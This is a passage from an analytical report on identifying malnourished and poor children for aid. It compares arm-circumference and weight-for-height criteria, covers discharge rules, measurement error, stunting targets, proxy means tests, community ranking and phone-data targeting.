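They are right, however, about a similar mistake in earlier studies. Many of these compared all children with a thin arm against all children with a low WHZ, and so counted those with both deficits on both sides. Doing this with Grellety and Golden's own data reverses the result, with death rates of 4.33 percent for all thin-arm children and 4.10 percent for all low-WHZ children. This reversal, an example of *Simpson's paradox*, occurs because children with both deficits, who had by far the highest death rate, made up 85 percent of the first group but only 71 percent of the second. The combined figures are a poor guide to the risk for children whom a tape-only programme would exclude, because none of those children has a thin arm.

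The Nigerian result also needs caution. After adjustment for age, sex and illness, children with only a low WHZ were 1.93 times as likely to die as those with only a thin arm, but just 14 thin-arm children died, and the interval runs from 1.10 to 3.39. Community workers there used an arm tape with a limit of 120 millimetres to decide which children to refer. Children with a low WHZ and a thicker arm had to reach the hospital some other way, perhaps because they were already very ill. This could make low WHZ look more dangerous than it is in the villages.

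The difference among children with oedema is harder to explain away. About 4.6 percent of those with oedema alone died, and 4.5 percent of those who also had a thin arm, but 18.1 percent of those who also had a low WHZ. Staff with only a measuring tape could not have told which of these children were in the most danger.

The same two researchers, Grellety and Golden, reviewed 21 datasets from the literature in *Severely malnourished children with a low weight-for-height have similar mortality* (2018) and found no difference in the risk of death between the two single-deficit groups. They judged most of the studies inadequate because of too few deaths, obsolete standards or a mixture of children with and without oedema. The field is also small. Golden or Grellety helped write every mortality study described here, and Briend co-wrote Dale and colleagues' paper in favour of the tape.

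These studies are strong evidence against the claim that children with a low WHZ alone can safely go without treatment. Supporters of a tape-only policy rely on that claim whenever they defend the policy on medical rather than practical grounds. The studies don't establish that a low WHZ is generally more dangerous than a thin arm.

### A tape-only programme in Pakistan

Pakistan's national protocol uses only arm circumference and oedema to admit and discharge children. In late 2021, Guesdon and colleagues added weight and height measurements to the routine work in Tando Allah Yar, a district of Sindh, without changing who received treatment. Community workers screened 8,459 children and clinics screened 8,818.

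After the researchers removed implausible readings, the community sample had 943 severe cases. Of these, 757, or 80.3 percent, had a low WHZ alone, so they did not qualify for severe malnutrition treatment under the protocol. In the clinics the share was 64.1 percent. Poor measurement may have inflated these figures somewhat. Workers took each measurement only once, and 11.5 percent of the children screened in the community had an implausible WHZ. Among children measured by the most careful workers, the share was still 74.5 percent.

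The results at discharge were also poor, although staff recorded 96 percent of the 714 children who left treatment during the study as recovered. When the researchers used both measures to assess 606 of the children recorded as recovered, 25.3 percent were still severely wasted by WHZ and only 15 percent were free of acute malnutrition altogether. The programme could not have noticed this, because it judged recovery with the same tape it used for admission. The protocol also let children leave once their arm reached 115 millimetres, after at least eight weeks, so some of the failure comes from a low exit cut-off. The study didn't follow them afterwards, so nobody knows how many of the children it counts as missed later died.

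According to UNICEF and WHO's *'Simplified Approaches' in relation to the new WHO Guideline* (2023), arm circumference can be the only body measurement a clinic uses to admit a child. But WHO still advises primary clinics to measure the weight and height of every child under five who comes in. A reasonable reading is that village workers can search with the arm tape while clinics look for the children it misses. A programme that cannot afford height boards could at least survey a sample of local children with both measures, to find out whether the tape misses 13 percent or 80 percent of severe cases.

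### A discharge rule that favoured the wrong children

In 2009, WHO and UNICEF advised programmes that admitted children by arm circumference to discharge them after a weight gain of 15 to 20 percent. This spared staff from measuring height and avoided the problem of children who were admitted with a thin arm but already had a WHZ high enough for discharge.

MSF used 15 percent in Burkina Faso, and Goossens and colleagues found that the thinnest children got the shortest treatment. Children who arrived with an arm circumference under 100 millimetres and recovered stayed 46.6 days on average, while those who arrived at 116 or 118 millimetres stayed 56.6 days. The thinnest children left with an average arm circumference of 119 millimetres, which still indicates moderate malnutrition, while the least thin left at 134 millimetres.

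The reason is that a percentage measures change from the starting point, not how far the child still has to go. If a child gains *r* grams a day for each kilogram it weighs, a 15 percent gain takes about 150/*r* days, whatever its starting weight. Very thin children gain faster in proportion to their weight when they get enough food. In Burkina Faso, the thinnest group gained 8.0 grams per kilogram per day and the least thin 4.7. If those rates held steady, a 15 percent gain would take about 19 days for the thinnest group and 32 for the least thin. Real stays were longer and differed less in length, partly because the programme kept every child for at least four weeks, but thinner groups still left sooner.

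A very thin child also needs to gain more than 15 percent. Suppose one child weighs 5 kilograms and would be out of danger at 6.5, while another weighs 7 and would be out of danger at 7.7. Under the rule, the first child would leave treatment at 5.75 kilograms, halfway to a safe weight, and the second would stay until 8.05.

In Gedaref, Sudan, MSF replaced the percentage with a fixed arm measurement. Children could leave when they were clinically well and their arm had measured more than 125 millimetres around at two consecutive visits. Dale and colleagues analysed 753 children who recovered there. Those with the thinnest arms on arrival now stayed longest, as they should, with a median of 75 days compared with 56 days for those with the least thin arms. The thinnest group gained a median of 37 percent of their starting weight, and the least thin group gained 17 percent.

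Of the 73 thinnest children in Gedaref, 72 passed the old threshold of 15 percent before they left, and most went well beyond it. Of those who arrived at 111 to 115 millimetres, 41 percent reached the arm cut-off without gaining more than 15 percent and would have stayed longer under the old rule. Overall, stays in Gedaref averaged 64 days, against 51 for comparable children in Burkina Faso, though Dale and colleagues attribute some of the difference to Gedaref's clinic visits being every two weeks instead of every week.

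The study compared two programmes in different countries and was not a trial, and it left out children who dropped out or died. Dale and colleagues also had no data on what happened after discharge, so they couldn't say whether 125 millimetres was the best level. The change in which children stayed longer is still convincing, because a child who starts further from a fixed level usually takes longer to reach it.

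WHO now rules out percentage weight gain as an exit criterion and requires recovery on both measures. UNICEF and WHO explain that a child could otherwise leave one clinic and qualify for admission at another on the same day. But they allow staff to discharge a child when only one measure has returned to normal, if the clinical team judges that the child no longer needs treatment.

Requiring both measures should prevent discharges like those in Pakistan, but it will keep some children in treatment longer, and there is little evidence about whether the extra weeks help. Thompson, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Infants and children 6–59 months of age with severe wasting*, note that this recommendation rests on evidence of very low certainty and call for randomized trials. They also cite studies in which between 0.6 and 10.4 percent of children died in the six months to two years after treatment.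 Children who meet every exit criterion can still return to the illness and hunger that caused their wasting.

### When the reading is wrong

Arm measurements are imprecise, so a child near the 115-millimetre cut-off can be put on the wrong side of it. If a child's arm truly measures 117 millimetres and a worker's readings are normally distributed around this value with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres, about 25 percent of readings will fall below 115, which is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the true value. If two workers measure the child independently, the chance that at least one gets a reading below 115 is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 percent.

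The same error gives a child whose arm truly measures 113 millimetres a 25 percent chance of a reading at or above the cut-off, which would keep the child out of the programme. But the two kinds of mistake don't balance, because many more children are just above the cut-off than just below it. In Schwinger and colleagues' data, children spent 19,216 months with arms between 115 and 125 millimetres and 7,275 months with arms under 115. Random error will therefore usually push more children into the programme than out of it. Repeated attempts add to this if only refused families return, and a mother who needs the food has good reason to return.

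A programme can reduce the error by measuring more than once and fixing in advance how to combine the readings. Dah, Ourohire and colleagues (2022) did this in a trial in Burkina Faso, described in *How does baseline anthropometry affect anthropometric outcomes in children receiving treatment*. Staff took each measurement three times, and the researchers used the middle value. For the child with an arm of 117 millimetres, this lowers the chance of a wrong result from 25 to about 16 percent. WHO's requirement of two consecutive visits similarly lowers the chance of discharging a child too early. A child whose arm is truly 123 millimetres has a 25 percent chance of reading 125 or more at one visit, but about a 6 percent chance of doing so at both. However, a child who truly measures 127 has only a 56 percent chance of passing both times, so some recovered children stay longer than they need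 to.

These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If the same worker always pulls the tape too tight, a second reading will repeat the first mistake. WHZ has further sources of error because it combines two measurements. Schwinger and colleagues found that in 964 measurements, about 2 percent of the total, the child had apparently become shorter since the last visit. Removing these and other implausible changes barely affected their results on mortality. Errors of this size matter much less in a study of thousands of children than in assessing a single child near the cut-off.

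Rounding causes a different kind of error. Workers who read a tape in a hurry tend to favour certain final digits, especially 0 and 5. Supervisors can check for this by counting final digits, since on a tape marked in millimetres each digit should appear in about a tenth of the readings. If a worker rounds everything to the nearest 5 millimetres, a 113-millimetre arm is recorded as 115 and the child no longer qualifies. This in effect lowers the admission cut-off to 112.5 millimetres. At the exit, a child measuring 123 is recorded as 125 and may leave too soon. Measuring again doesn't help, because the worker will probably round the same way.

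In MSF's Burkina Faso programme, the heaping came from the tape itself, which was marked only at even millimetres. Goossens and colleagues note that many children recorded at 118 millimetres probably measured 117 or 119. Because the admission limit was 118, the programme was admitting some children whose arms were slightly too thick. The researchers expected these errors to cancel out in such a large group. That is reasonable for an average but not for admissions, because reading 119 as 118 admits a child who is over the limit, while reading 117 as 118 changes nothing.

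The programme also recorded 12,090 children at 116 or 118 millimetres, more than twice as many as the 5,378 at 112 or 114. Regular screening could produce this pattern by catching children soon after they became thin enough to qualify, but so could workers who sometimes read the tape generously to get a hungry child admitted. A supervisor would have to measure some of the children again to tell which it was. Workers whose superiors judge them on children's growth may instead have a reason to read the tape too high.

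### Stunting as a national target

Height-for-age is much less useful for deciding whom to feed this week. Children fall behind in height slowly, over months or years, and a few weeks of treatment do little to help them catch up. Goossens and colleagues saw no significant change in height-for-age during treatment, and Dah and colleagues saw none over eight weeks. Among the Nigerian inpatients, 88.5 percent were stunted, and they were no more likely to die than the rest. Stunting can still add to the danger for a child who is also wasted. In Dah and colleagues' trial, 14 percent of children who were both severely stunted and severely wasted recovered within eight weeks, compared with 36 percent of the others.

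Stunting does describe populations well, because WHO based its growth standards on children whose living conditions did not hold back their growth. In such a population, about 2.3 percent of children fall below −2 standard deviations because some healthy children are short. *Maternal Height-standardized Prevalence of Stunting in 67 Low- and Middle-income Countries* gives an average stunting rate of 27.8 percent for the countries it covers. If heights vary as much as in the standards, a figure that high means the average child is about 1.4 standard deviations shorter than expected.

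Most of the children in such a population have therefore probably lost some height, including many who are not stunted. A child at −1.5 might have reached the median in a better environment, while a child at −2.1 may just have short parents. A programme that treated only children below −2 would treat some healthy children and miss many unhealthy ones. *Complementary and alternative metrics for tracking population-level trends in child linear growth* describes the cut-off as statistical, not biological, and warns that people misread it as a way to classify individual children. It also confirms that stunting rates across 63 countries are fairly strongly related to child mortality, national income and mothers' education.

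Governments and international bodies nevertheless adopted reducing stunting as a goal in itself. *The stunting syndrome in developing countries* (Prendergast and Humphrey, 2014) cites a target of a 40 percent reduction between 2010 and 2025. In *What Does Stunting Really Mean?*, Leroy and Frongillo (2019) credit this focus with winning attention and support for child nutrition. But they argue that it rests on the mistaken assumption that whatever makes children taller will also improve things associated with height, such as their development. Poverty, infection and poor care can make a child shorter and slow their learning. A supplement that adds a centimetre of height without changing any of these may not improve the child's learning.

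A ministry that counts only stunting can also mistake a successful programme for a failure. Teaching parents to talk and play with their children, for example, might improve the children's development without making them taller. *Child development with the D-score* notes that height is only weakly related to development once age is taken into account, and that it responds poorly to rapid changes. Raiten and Bremer (2020), in *Exploring the Nutritional Ecology of Stunting*, list causes that start before birth, including the mother's nutrition in pregnancy, so a government that responds to the target only by handing out food may find that even height improves less than it hoped.

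When the target counts children below a line, a ministry under pressure to meet it also has an incentive to concentrate on those just below the line. Moving a child's height-for-age score from −2.1 to −1.9 reduces the stunting rate, while moving another child's from −3.5 to −2.5 leaves it unchanged, although the second child has gained five times as much. The ministry could avoid this by also reporting the average score, which counts every child's gain.

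Redefining stunting can also change the figure. Some researchers want to adjust stunting rates for mothers' height, since short mothers tend to have short children whatever the children eat. The study of 67 countries found that this lowers the average rate from 27.8 to 23.3 percent and changes the ranking of countries considerably, with Guatemala, Bangladesh and Nepal gaining the most. The adjustment may help separate a country's present conditions from inherited height, but Leroy, Frongillo and Borghi (2022), in *Using height-adjusted stunting prevalence will fail disadvantaged children worldwide*, reject it as "dangerous and unethical". Many mothers are short because they grew up in poverty, so adjusting for their height would remove part of that harm from the figures without making any child better off.

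## Building and testing a poverty score

A proxy means test estimates a household's consumption, usually without measuring the children in it. Chile introduced a rudimentary version in 1979. At least 60 countries now use one, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), which criticizes the method. How well such a score serves children depends on how accurately it identifies poor households and how many children in need live in them.

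### From a survey to a scorecard

Statisticians fit the formula to a sample survey of consumption and visible traits, usually by ordinary least squares regression, which chooses the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible:

ln(*c*) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *e*

Here *c* is consumption per person, each *x* is a trait, each *b* is the weight on that trait, and *e* is the part the traits don't explain. Using the logarithm makes each weight roughly a percentage and keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit. The statisticians multiply the weights by 100 and round them so that a clerk can add up the scorecard. The weights below are invented.

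| Trait | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Each child under 15 | −0.15 | −15 |
| Head finished secondary school | 0.25 | 25 |
| Concrete floor | 0.20 | 20 |
| Refrigerator | 0.30 | 30 |
| Lives in the capital region | 0.15 | 15 |

Suppose a household with a score of zero consumes an estimated 60 a month per person. A family with three children, an earth floor and no refrigerator scores −45, which gives an estimate of 60 × *e*^−0.45, or about 38. The same family with a concrete floor and a refrigerator scores 5, for an estimate of about 63. The weights reflect correlations in the survey, not causes. If a neighbour gives the first family an old refrigerator, its score rises by 30 points even though its income hasn't changed.

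The agency next has to collect data on these traits from everyone it might help. Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017), in *Exclusion by design*, a critique published by the International Labour Office, report that a typical interview takes about 20 minutes and that an interviewer visits about eight households a day. Interviewers for Pakistan's Benazir Income Support Programme reached 85 percent of households, while Indonesia's survey covered only 40 percent. Georgia instead has families apply and sends an interviewer to each applicant, which costs more.

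Finally, the agency sets a cut-off. It can accept every household whose estimated consumption is below the poverty line, or rank the households and accept as many as the budget allows. These two rules can produce programmes of very different sizes.

### Why the poorest look less poor

A regression gives every household the average for households with the same traits. Among families with earth floors and no refrigerator, some are destitute and others get by, but they all receive the same estimate. The poorest families are usually poor partly for reasons the formula leaves out, such as an illness or a failed harvest, so their estimates are too high. Rich families' estimates are too low because the formula also leaves out some of the reasons they are rich.

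The size of this effect depends on *R*², the share of the variation in consumption that the formula explains. Kidd and colleagues put *R*² between 40 and 60 percent for most formulas used in developing countries. Least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with the predictions, so the covariance between predicted and actual values equals the variance of the predictions, which is *R*² times the variance of the actual values. If both are normally distributed, a household's prediction is on average only *R*² times as far from the mean as its true value.

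Suppose that the typical household consumes 100 a month per person and that the standard deviation of log consumption is 0.6. A family that consumes 30 is about two standard deviations below the mean. If the score has an *R*² of 0.5, its prediction for that family will on average be one standard deviation below the mean, or about 55. For a family that consumes 330, the average prediction will be about 180.

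This affects the number of places if the agency uses a poverty line. In the same example, a fifth of households consume less than about 60, but only about 12 percent are predicted to. An agency that applied the line to its predictions would leave out at least two-fifths of the poor, even if every household it selected were poor. It can fix the shortage of places by ranking households and taking the lowest fifth, but this doesn't correct errors in the ranking. Stretching the predictions back out doesn't correct them either, because the order stays the same.

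*Quantile regression* can improve the ranking somewhat. It estimates a chosen point in the distribution for households with the same traits, such as the level that a fifth of them fall below, so the weights can reflect what separates the poor from the very poor. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test*, compared methods on data from nine African countries and found that methods that focus on the poor in this way generally do better than the standard formula.

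### How many poor households the scores miss

Under the normal distribution, a formula with an *R*² of 0.5 that selects the lowest-scoring fifth of households will miss about 43 percent of the poorest fifth. If it selects a tenth, it will miss about 53 percent of the poorest tenth. Real formulas do a little worse, typically missing about 50 percent of the poorest fifth and 60 percent of the poorest tenth in simulations by Kidd and colleagues for Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan, Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Uganda. Kidd and colleagues suggest that the errors are larger among the poorest partly because least squares fits the middle of the distribution best.

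These error rates are high, but the formula does better than a lottery. A lottery with the same number of places would miss 80 percent of the poorest fifth and 90 percent of the poorest tenth. The formula finds about two and a half times as many of the poorest fifth as a lottery would, and four times as many of the poorest tenth. Kidd and colleagues write that calling the method a lottery is a reasonable assessment, but their own figures don't support this.

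Some of Kidd and colleagues' other figures combine the formula's mistakes with exclusions caused by a shortage of places. In Rwanda, a formula selected households for a programme covering a fifth of the population, and three-quarters of those households were in the poorest 40 percent. Kidd and colleagues object that the programme would still leave out 63 percent of the poorest 40 percent. But the programme has places for only half of that group, so even a perfect score would leave out 50 percent, and the formula accounts for only the other 13 percentage points.

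Poverty scores sometimes perform much worse in practice than in simulations. The Hunger Safety Net Programme in northern Kenya missed 62 percent of its target group, the poorest 26 percent of households. Selecting 26 percent of households at random would have missed 74 percent of that group. In Georgia, whose formula is one of the most accurate, the programme missed about half of the poorest 15 percent as measured by consumption and about 66 percent as measured by income. Bad data collection explains part of the gap. In Indonesia's 2011 survey, interviewers recorded an average of 14.7 percent of answers incorrectly, and more than 37 percent in one area. Some families also distort their answers once they know what affects the score.

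Simulations also overstate accuracy because analysts often test a formula on the same survey they fitted it to, and some of its weights reflect accidents of that sample. Analysts can address this by fitting the formula on part of the survey and testing it on the rest. Errors in the survey's consumption figures, which the tests treat as the truth, are harder to deal with. In *A very poor means test*, Gazeaud points to evidence that these errors are systematic, with high-consumption households tending to understate their consumption relative to low-consumption ones, and argues that published accuracy may therefore be too high. If large families forget more of what they ate, for instance, a formula can end up predicting their underreported consumption, and a test against the same survey will count those predictions as accurate.

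Even when calculated correctly, accuracy measures usually leave out how poor the misclassified households are, as Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023) point out in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*. Suppose the poverty line is 60 and two formulas each miss ten poor families. The first misses families that consume 58, and the second misses families that consume 25. Both have the same exclusion error, but the second does far more harm to the families it misses.

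Brown and colleagues found that standard formulas filter out many households that are not poor, but in doing so also exclude many that are. In their 2016 working paper, none of the methods brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its starting level, even with a budget that could have eliminated poverty if the government had known everyone's consumption.

The World Bank has financed and promoted proxy means tests for years, but its defence of them is modest. Grosh and colleagues accept that the method has built-in error. They prefer a verified means test wherever the records allow one, or a hybrid that adds estimates of informal income to the verified part. Chile itself has since moved to means testing. The defence is reasonable if the budget is fixed. A ministry with money for a fifth of households has to choose them somehow, and the formula does much better than a lottery.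 Kidd and colleagues reply that the ministry should find more money, and changing the formula can't settle that disagreement about the budget.

### Asking the neighbours

Villagers often know who is poor without a formula. Kidd and colleagues quote an informant in northern Kenya whose village had ranked a blind old woman with no family as its poorest resident, but the computer had left her off the list.

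*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known test of community ranking, an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages. Some villages used a proxy means test, some held meetings where residents ranked every household from richest to poorest, and some combined the two methods. Measured against household consumption, the proxy means test misclassified about 30 percent of households and the community ranking about 33 percent.

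Kidd and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that the formula excluded 51 percent of its target group, the poorest 30 percent of households. Those excluded were about 15 percent of all households. Because the number of places was fixed, roughly as many households outside the target group were included by mistake, so the formula misclassified about 30 percent of all households. Both figures are correct, but quoting the 30 percent error rate makes the method look better than quoting the 51 percent exclusion rate.

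The villagers were more satisfied with the community ranking, although it matched consumption slightly less well. Alatas and colleagues found no sign that village elites had captured the process. Residents seemed to define poverty differently from the economists, so some of the extra 3 points may not be mistakes. If neighbours rank a widow with small children as poorer than a man who consumes equally little but could find work, their ranking may suit a children's programme better than consumption does, though they probably know less about how a family divides its food.

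Neighbours do not select recipients equally well everywhere. In the Church of Sweden's study, a Rwandan programme that used community selection missed 97 percent of its intended recipients, although a proxy means test in Guatemala was almost as bad, at 96 percent. Grosh and colleagues warn that community selection may not work in cities where people hardly know their neighbours, or in places divided by ethnicity or conflict. Many programmes combine the two methods. In Grosh and colleagues' data, communities helped select recipients in 31 percent of the cases that used a proxy means test.

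### Undernourished children outside poor households

Suppose now that the score worked perfectly and every poor household got help. How many undernourished children would that reach?

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017), in *Are Poor Individuals Mainly Found in Poor Households*, used body measurements of 390,000 women and children in 30 countries of sub-Saharan Africa to test whether undernourished people live mainly in poor households. For most of the analysis they ranked households by a wealth index built from assets, housing, water and sanitation, much the same traits that go into a poverty score. About three-quarters of the undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households, and about half lived outside the poorest 40 percent. Their published article, *Most of Africa’s Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children* (2019), reaches the same conclusion.

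The table shows the share of stunted and wasted children whom a programme would reach if it selected the lowest fifth, or the lowest 40 percent, of each ranking.

| Ranking | Stunted, lowest fifth | Stunted, lowest 40% | Wasted, lowest fifth | Wasted, lowest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household wealth index | 29% | 55% | 27% | 51% |
| Household consumption per person (fewer countries) | 33% | 56% | 33% | 57% |
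| Formula fitted to nutrition, household traits | 29% | 53% | 32% | 55% |
| The same, with traits of the child and mother | 33% | 58% | 37% | 60% |

Poor households have more children, so the poorest fifth of households contained about 23.5 percent of children under five. They contained 29 percent of the stunted children, which is only slightly more than expected by chance. The figures imply that roughly 40 percent of young children in the poorest fifth were stunted, compared with 30 percent of the others.

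Stunting was too common for the poorest fifth of households to contain all the stunted children. About 32 percent of children were stunted, so even if every child in the poorest fifth had been stunted, they would have made up less than three-quarters of the total. This limit partly explains why poor households contain a smaller share of the stunted children in countries where stunting is more common. In Gabon, where 13 percent of children were stunted, the poorest fifth of households contained 54 percent of them, compared with 20 percent in Niger, where 36 percent of children were stunted. But the limit can't explain the results for wasting. Only 9 percent of children were affected, so all of them could have lived in the poorest fifth of households, but only about a quarter did.

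One plausible explanation is that families share food unequally. Brown and colleagues tested this in seven countries by replacing each child's score with the average for the children in the household, and doing the same for adults. If unequal sharing were the main cause, this should place many more undernourished people in poor households. The share of undernourished women living in the poorest fifth of households rose only from 23 to about 25 percent. The share stayed at 29 percent for stunted children and at 27 or 28 percent for wasted children. This is good evidence that differences between children in the same household matter little here. It doesn't rule out that adults eat food the children need, because the test didn't remove the difference between adults and children, and it couldn't change the score of a child who was the only young child in the household.

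Disease is a more promising explanation. A child with repeated diarrhoea absorbs less food, and having more money doesn't protect a family from bad drains or neighbours without a toilet. In most countries surveyed, recent diarrhoea and fever were nearly as common among children in richer households as in poorer ones. Brown and colleagues call disease a likely contributor, but they couldn't estimate how much of the pattern it explains.

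Errors in measuring children must weaken the link between undernutrition and wealth to some extent. Infants are the hardest to measure, so Brown and colleagues repeated the analysis without children under 18 months. The poorest fifth still contained only 29 percent of the stunted children and 28 percent of the wasted ones. They also considered whether the worst-nourished poor children had already died and so were missing from the surveys. If every child who died had been undernourished, the poorest fifth would have contained 28 percent of the stunted children instead of 29, so deaths don't explain the weak link either.

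For the last two rows of the table, Brown and colleagues changed the label, fitting new formulas to children's height and weight instead of household consumption. With household traits alone, the new formulas were barely better at identifying stunted children. After they added the child's age and sex and facts about the mother, the lowest fifth contained 33 percent of the stunted children and 37 percent of the wasted ones. This was an improvement, especially for wasting, but a programme that used the best of these formulas to select a fifth of children would still miss about two-thirds of each group. Brown and colleagues conclude that nutrition programmes need either much more information about individuals or nearly universal coverage.

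A poverty score can still be useful for fighting poverty. Nutrition is only one part of a child's wellbeing, and money may help a poor child who is growing normally to stay in school or see a doctor. But it would be a mistake to use a list of poor households to decide who gets nutritional treatment when a health worker can measure each child with a tape.

### A chain of proxies

A simple calculation shows why improving the score helps these children so little. Suppose that the score correlates with consumption at 0.7, which corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.5, and that consumption correlates with child nutrition at 0.3. If the score carries no information about nutrition except through consumption, the correlations multiply:

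0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

The score has a correlation of about 0.2 with children's nutrition, so it explains about 4 percent of the variation. Assuming normal distributions, a programme that selected the lowest-scoring fifth of children would find about 29 percent of the worst-nourished fifth. A perfect measure of consumption would raise the correlation to 0.3 and the share found to about 33 percent. Better surveys, algorithms and interviewers could therefore help the programme find at most about 4 more of every 100 of the worst-nourished children.

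The figure of 0.3 is fairly high. Brown and colleagues regressed height-for-age on consumption in seven countries, with both variables in standard deviations, which makes the slope of a simple regression equal to the correlation. The coefficients ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 and averaged about 0.19. For the wealth index, the average coefficient was 0.29 for height-for-age but only 0.09 for weight-for-height. A formula designed to find poor households is therefore almost no help in identifying children who are wasted, meaning too thin for their height.

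The assumption that the score adds nothing beyond consumption is probably false, and the general formula shows how much depends on it. If *s* is the score, *c* consumption and *n* nutrition, then

*r*ₛₙ = *r*ₛ꜀ *r*꜀ₙ + *p* √((1 − *r*ₛ꜀²)(1 − *r*꜀ₙ²))

where *p* is the correlation between score and nutrition that remains after allowing for consumption. With the numbers above, the square root is about 0.68, so even a *p* of 0.15 would raise the overall correlation from 0.21 to about 0.31. A positive *p* is plausible. Many poverty scores count toilets, water supply and parents' schooling, which may affect a child's health at any level of consumption. In five of the seven countries with both measures, the wealth index was more strongly related to height than consumption was. A designer who cares about children could make use of this by keeping the traits that predict their health, even if those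 traits add little to the prediction of consumption.

### Phone records and satellite images

Governments have also tried to estimate poverty without interviewing everyone. When COVID-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government had no full registry of households, and sending out interviewers would have been slow and risky. It set up Novissi, an emergency cash programme that paid people through their mobile phones. To extend it to rural areas, researchers used satellite images to help find the poorest districts. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their consumption and trained a model to predict consumption from records of phone use.

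Aiken, Bellue and colleagues compared the phone model with other ways of targeting aid in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). The phone model made 4 to 21 percent fewer exclusion errors than the geographic options Togo's government had considered. It made 9 to 35 percent more than methods that need a full registry, such as a proxy means test, but Togo could not have used those methods that year.

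Grosh and colleagues draw a similar lesson about machine learning in general. They tested many algorithms on the kind of data that ordinary poverty scores use and found few sizable differences between them. They think better data may improve accuracy more than more sophisticated methods, and that phone and satellite data are most valuable in a crisis or after a war, when ordinary data are missing or out of date.

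They also point out that the new methods often add another proxy to the chain. Many satellite maps of poverty come from models trained on surveys that recorded a wealth index but not consumption, so the models use one proxy to predict another. Suppose that satellite data correlate with the index at 0.7, the index with consumption at 0.6, and consumption with child nutrition at 0.3. If the satellite data are related to nutrition only through these links, the correlation between the two is about 0.13, and the images explain less than 2 percent of the variation in nutrition. Phone data have another problem for a children's programme, because a phone belongs to an adult. The records may show that the owner makes few calls, but not how many children live in the house or whether the household has another phone.

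Researchers are also finding new uses for the older method. *Social protection in Kenya*, a 2025 working paper, designs a proxy means test as a step towards universal health coverage. The test estimates consumption, which is a fairly direct measure of whether a family can afford health cover but a much worse guide to which children need a doctor.

### How scores go out of date

A score describes a household on the day of the interview, but agencies often rely on it for years. Kidd and colleagues followed Ugandan households that a formula had correctly placed in the poorest fifth in 2011. By 2013, only 55 percent would still have been correctly selected. About 38 percent were no longer in the poorest fifth by spending, 21 percent had scores above the cut-off, and some households were in both groups. In Pakistan, researchers surveyed families receiving Benazir payments in three years. Only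 22 percent were below the poverty line in all three, and 20 percent were below it in none.

Some of this movement is measurement error. If a family forgets to report a sack of rice in one survey and remembers it in the next, it appears to have escaped from poverty. Nobody can tell from two surveys alone how much of the change is error. But some families do become poor because they lost a breadwinner or had a bad harvest, and if this happens after the interview, they can't qualify until the next one.

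Many years can pass between surveys. Pakistan surveyed its households in 2009 and had not repeated the survey when Kidd and colleagues wrote in 2017. Some parts of Mexico went more than ten years without a new registration. Governments put these surveys off because of the cost. Pakistan's cost about $60 million, and Indonesia's cost about $100 million in 2015. The Kenyan programme spent around $10 million on 380,000 households, or about $26 for each.

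Surveying every household again updates the answers, but the weights can also go out of date. When few people own mobile phones, owning one is a good sign that a household is well off, but once almost everyone has one it shows very little. An agency that keeps the old weights will go on treating phone owners as well off, however recently it interviewed them. To update the weights, its statisticians need a new consumption survey of only a sample of households, which is usually cheaper than visiting all of them.

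Neither remedy does much for a family in sudden trouble. Kidd and colleagues met a Zambian couple in their eighties who were caring for a disabled son of about 60. They had almost no income, but the programme had rejected them, almost certainly because they still lived in the brick house with a concrete floor that they had built when they could work. Grosh and colleagues recommend letting families apply at any time, which helps those who have never had an interview. It would not have helped this couple, because a second interviewer would have recorded the same floor. Nor would it help the family with three children in the invented scorecard if the father lost his job, because their score would stay at 5 until they sold the refrigerator.

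Grosh and colleagues agree that the proxy means test responds slowly because its weights reflect long-term living standards. They mention attempts to add measures of drought and other disasters to the score, and suggest that phone data may help because they change faster. A drought measure can identify a district whose harvest has failed, but to reach children whose father is ill in a good year, an agency has to ask about illness directly.

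## Foreseeing how families and local officials respond

An agency that helps parents who say they are ill gives healthy parents a reason to say so too. Any question or measurement that decides who gets help can have this effect, so designers need to work out in advance what people might do to qualify and how that would affect the child.

Families can respond in four main ways. They can misreport their circumstances, for example by hiding a television before the interviewer arrives. They can change their circumstances to meet the programme's criteria in a way that does nothing for the child, such as selling the family's milk cow to get under an asset limit. They can make a real improvement, as when a mother starts taking her child for check-ups because the programme requires it. And they can share the benefit with people it wasn't meant for.

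False reports and useless changes are both gaming, but they need different remedies. A second interviewer may find a television that a family hid, but if the family really has got rid of its cow, the interviewer will only confirm that it's gone. Sharing the help doesn't distort the measurement, but it reduces how much reaches the child.

### Children who gained less weight in Brazil

A family might hold back a child's growth to keep a benefit that is meant to improve it. Morris and colleagues raised this possibility in *Conditional cash transfers are associated with a small reduction in the rate* (2004), a study of a programme in north-east Brazil that paid poor families if they used preventive health services.

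In four municipalities, administrative errors had excluded some families the programme had selected. The researchers regarded these errors as close to random. They compared 1,387 children under seven whose families received the money with 502 matched children from the excluded families. Six months after payments began, the children in the programme were 0.13 standard deviations lighter for their age than the excluded children, after adjustment for other differences.

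The researchers also copied up to ten past weights from each child's growth card, for 472 children under three in the programme and 158 excluded children. Each additional month in the programme was associated with 31 grams less weight gain than among excluded children of the same age. The two results are about the same size. One standard deviation of weight is roughly 1.4 kilograms for a two-year-old, so 0.13 standard deviations is about 180 grams, and six months at 31 grams a month is 186 grams. The loss is small for any one child, but the programme was meant to increase weight gain.

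Morris and colleagues conjectured that families may have thought the payments would stop if the child started to grow well. That would have been a mistake, since the programme paid for the use of health services, not for poor growth, but it is an easy one to make when the same health system weighs the children.

The difference could also have arisen without anyone holding back food. The errors may not have been random. If clerks made more mistakes with slightly better-off families, the excluded children would have been heavier anyway, and matching only removes differences that the researchers could measure. The growth cards may also be misleading, because families who had to attend clinics may have had their children weighed at different times from families who went only when they chose to, though this explains the difference at six months less well. The money may also have changed what small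 children ate or who looked after them, sometimes for the worse.

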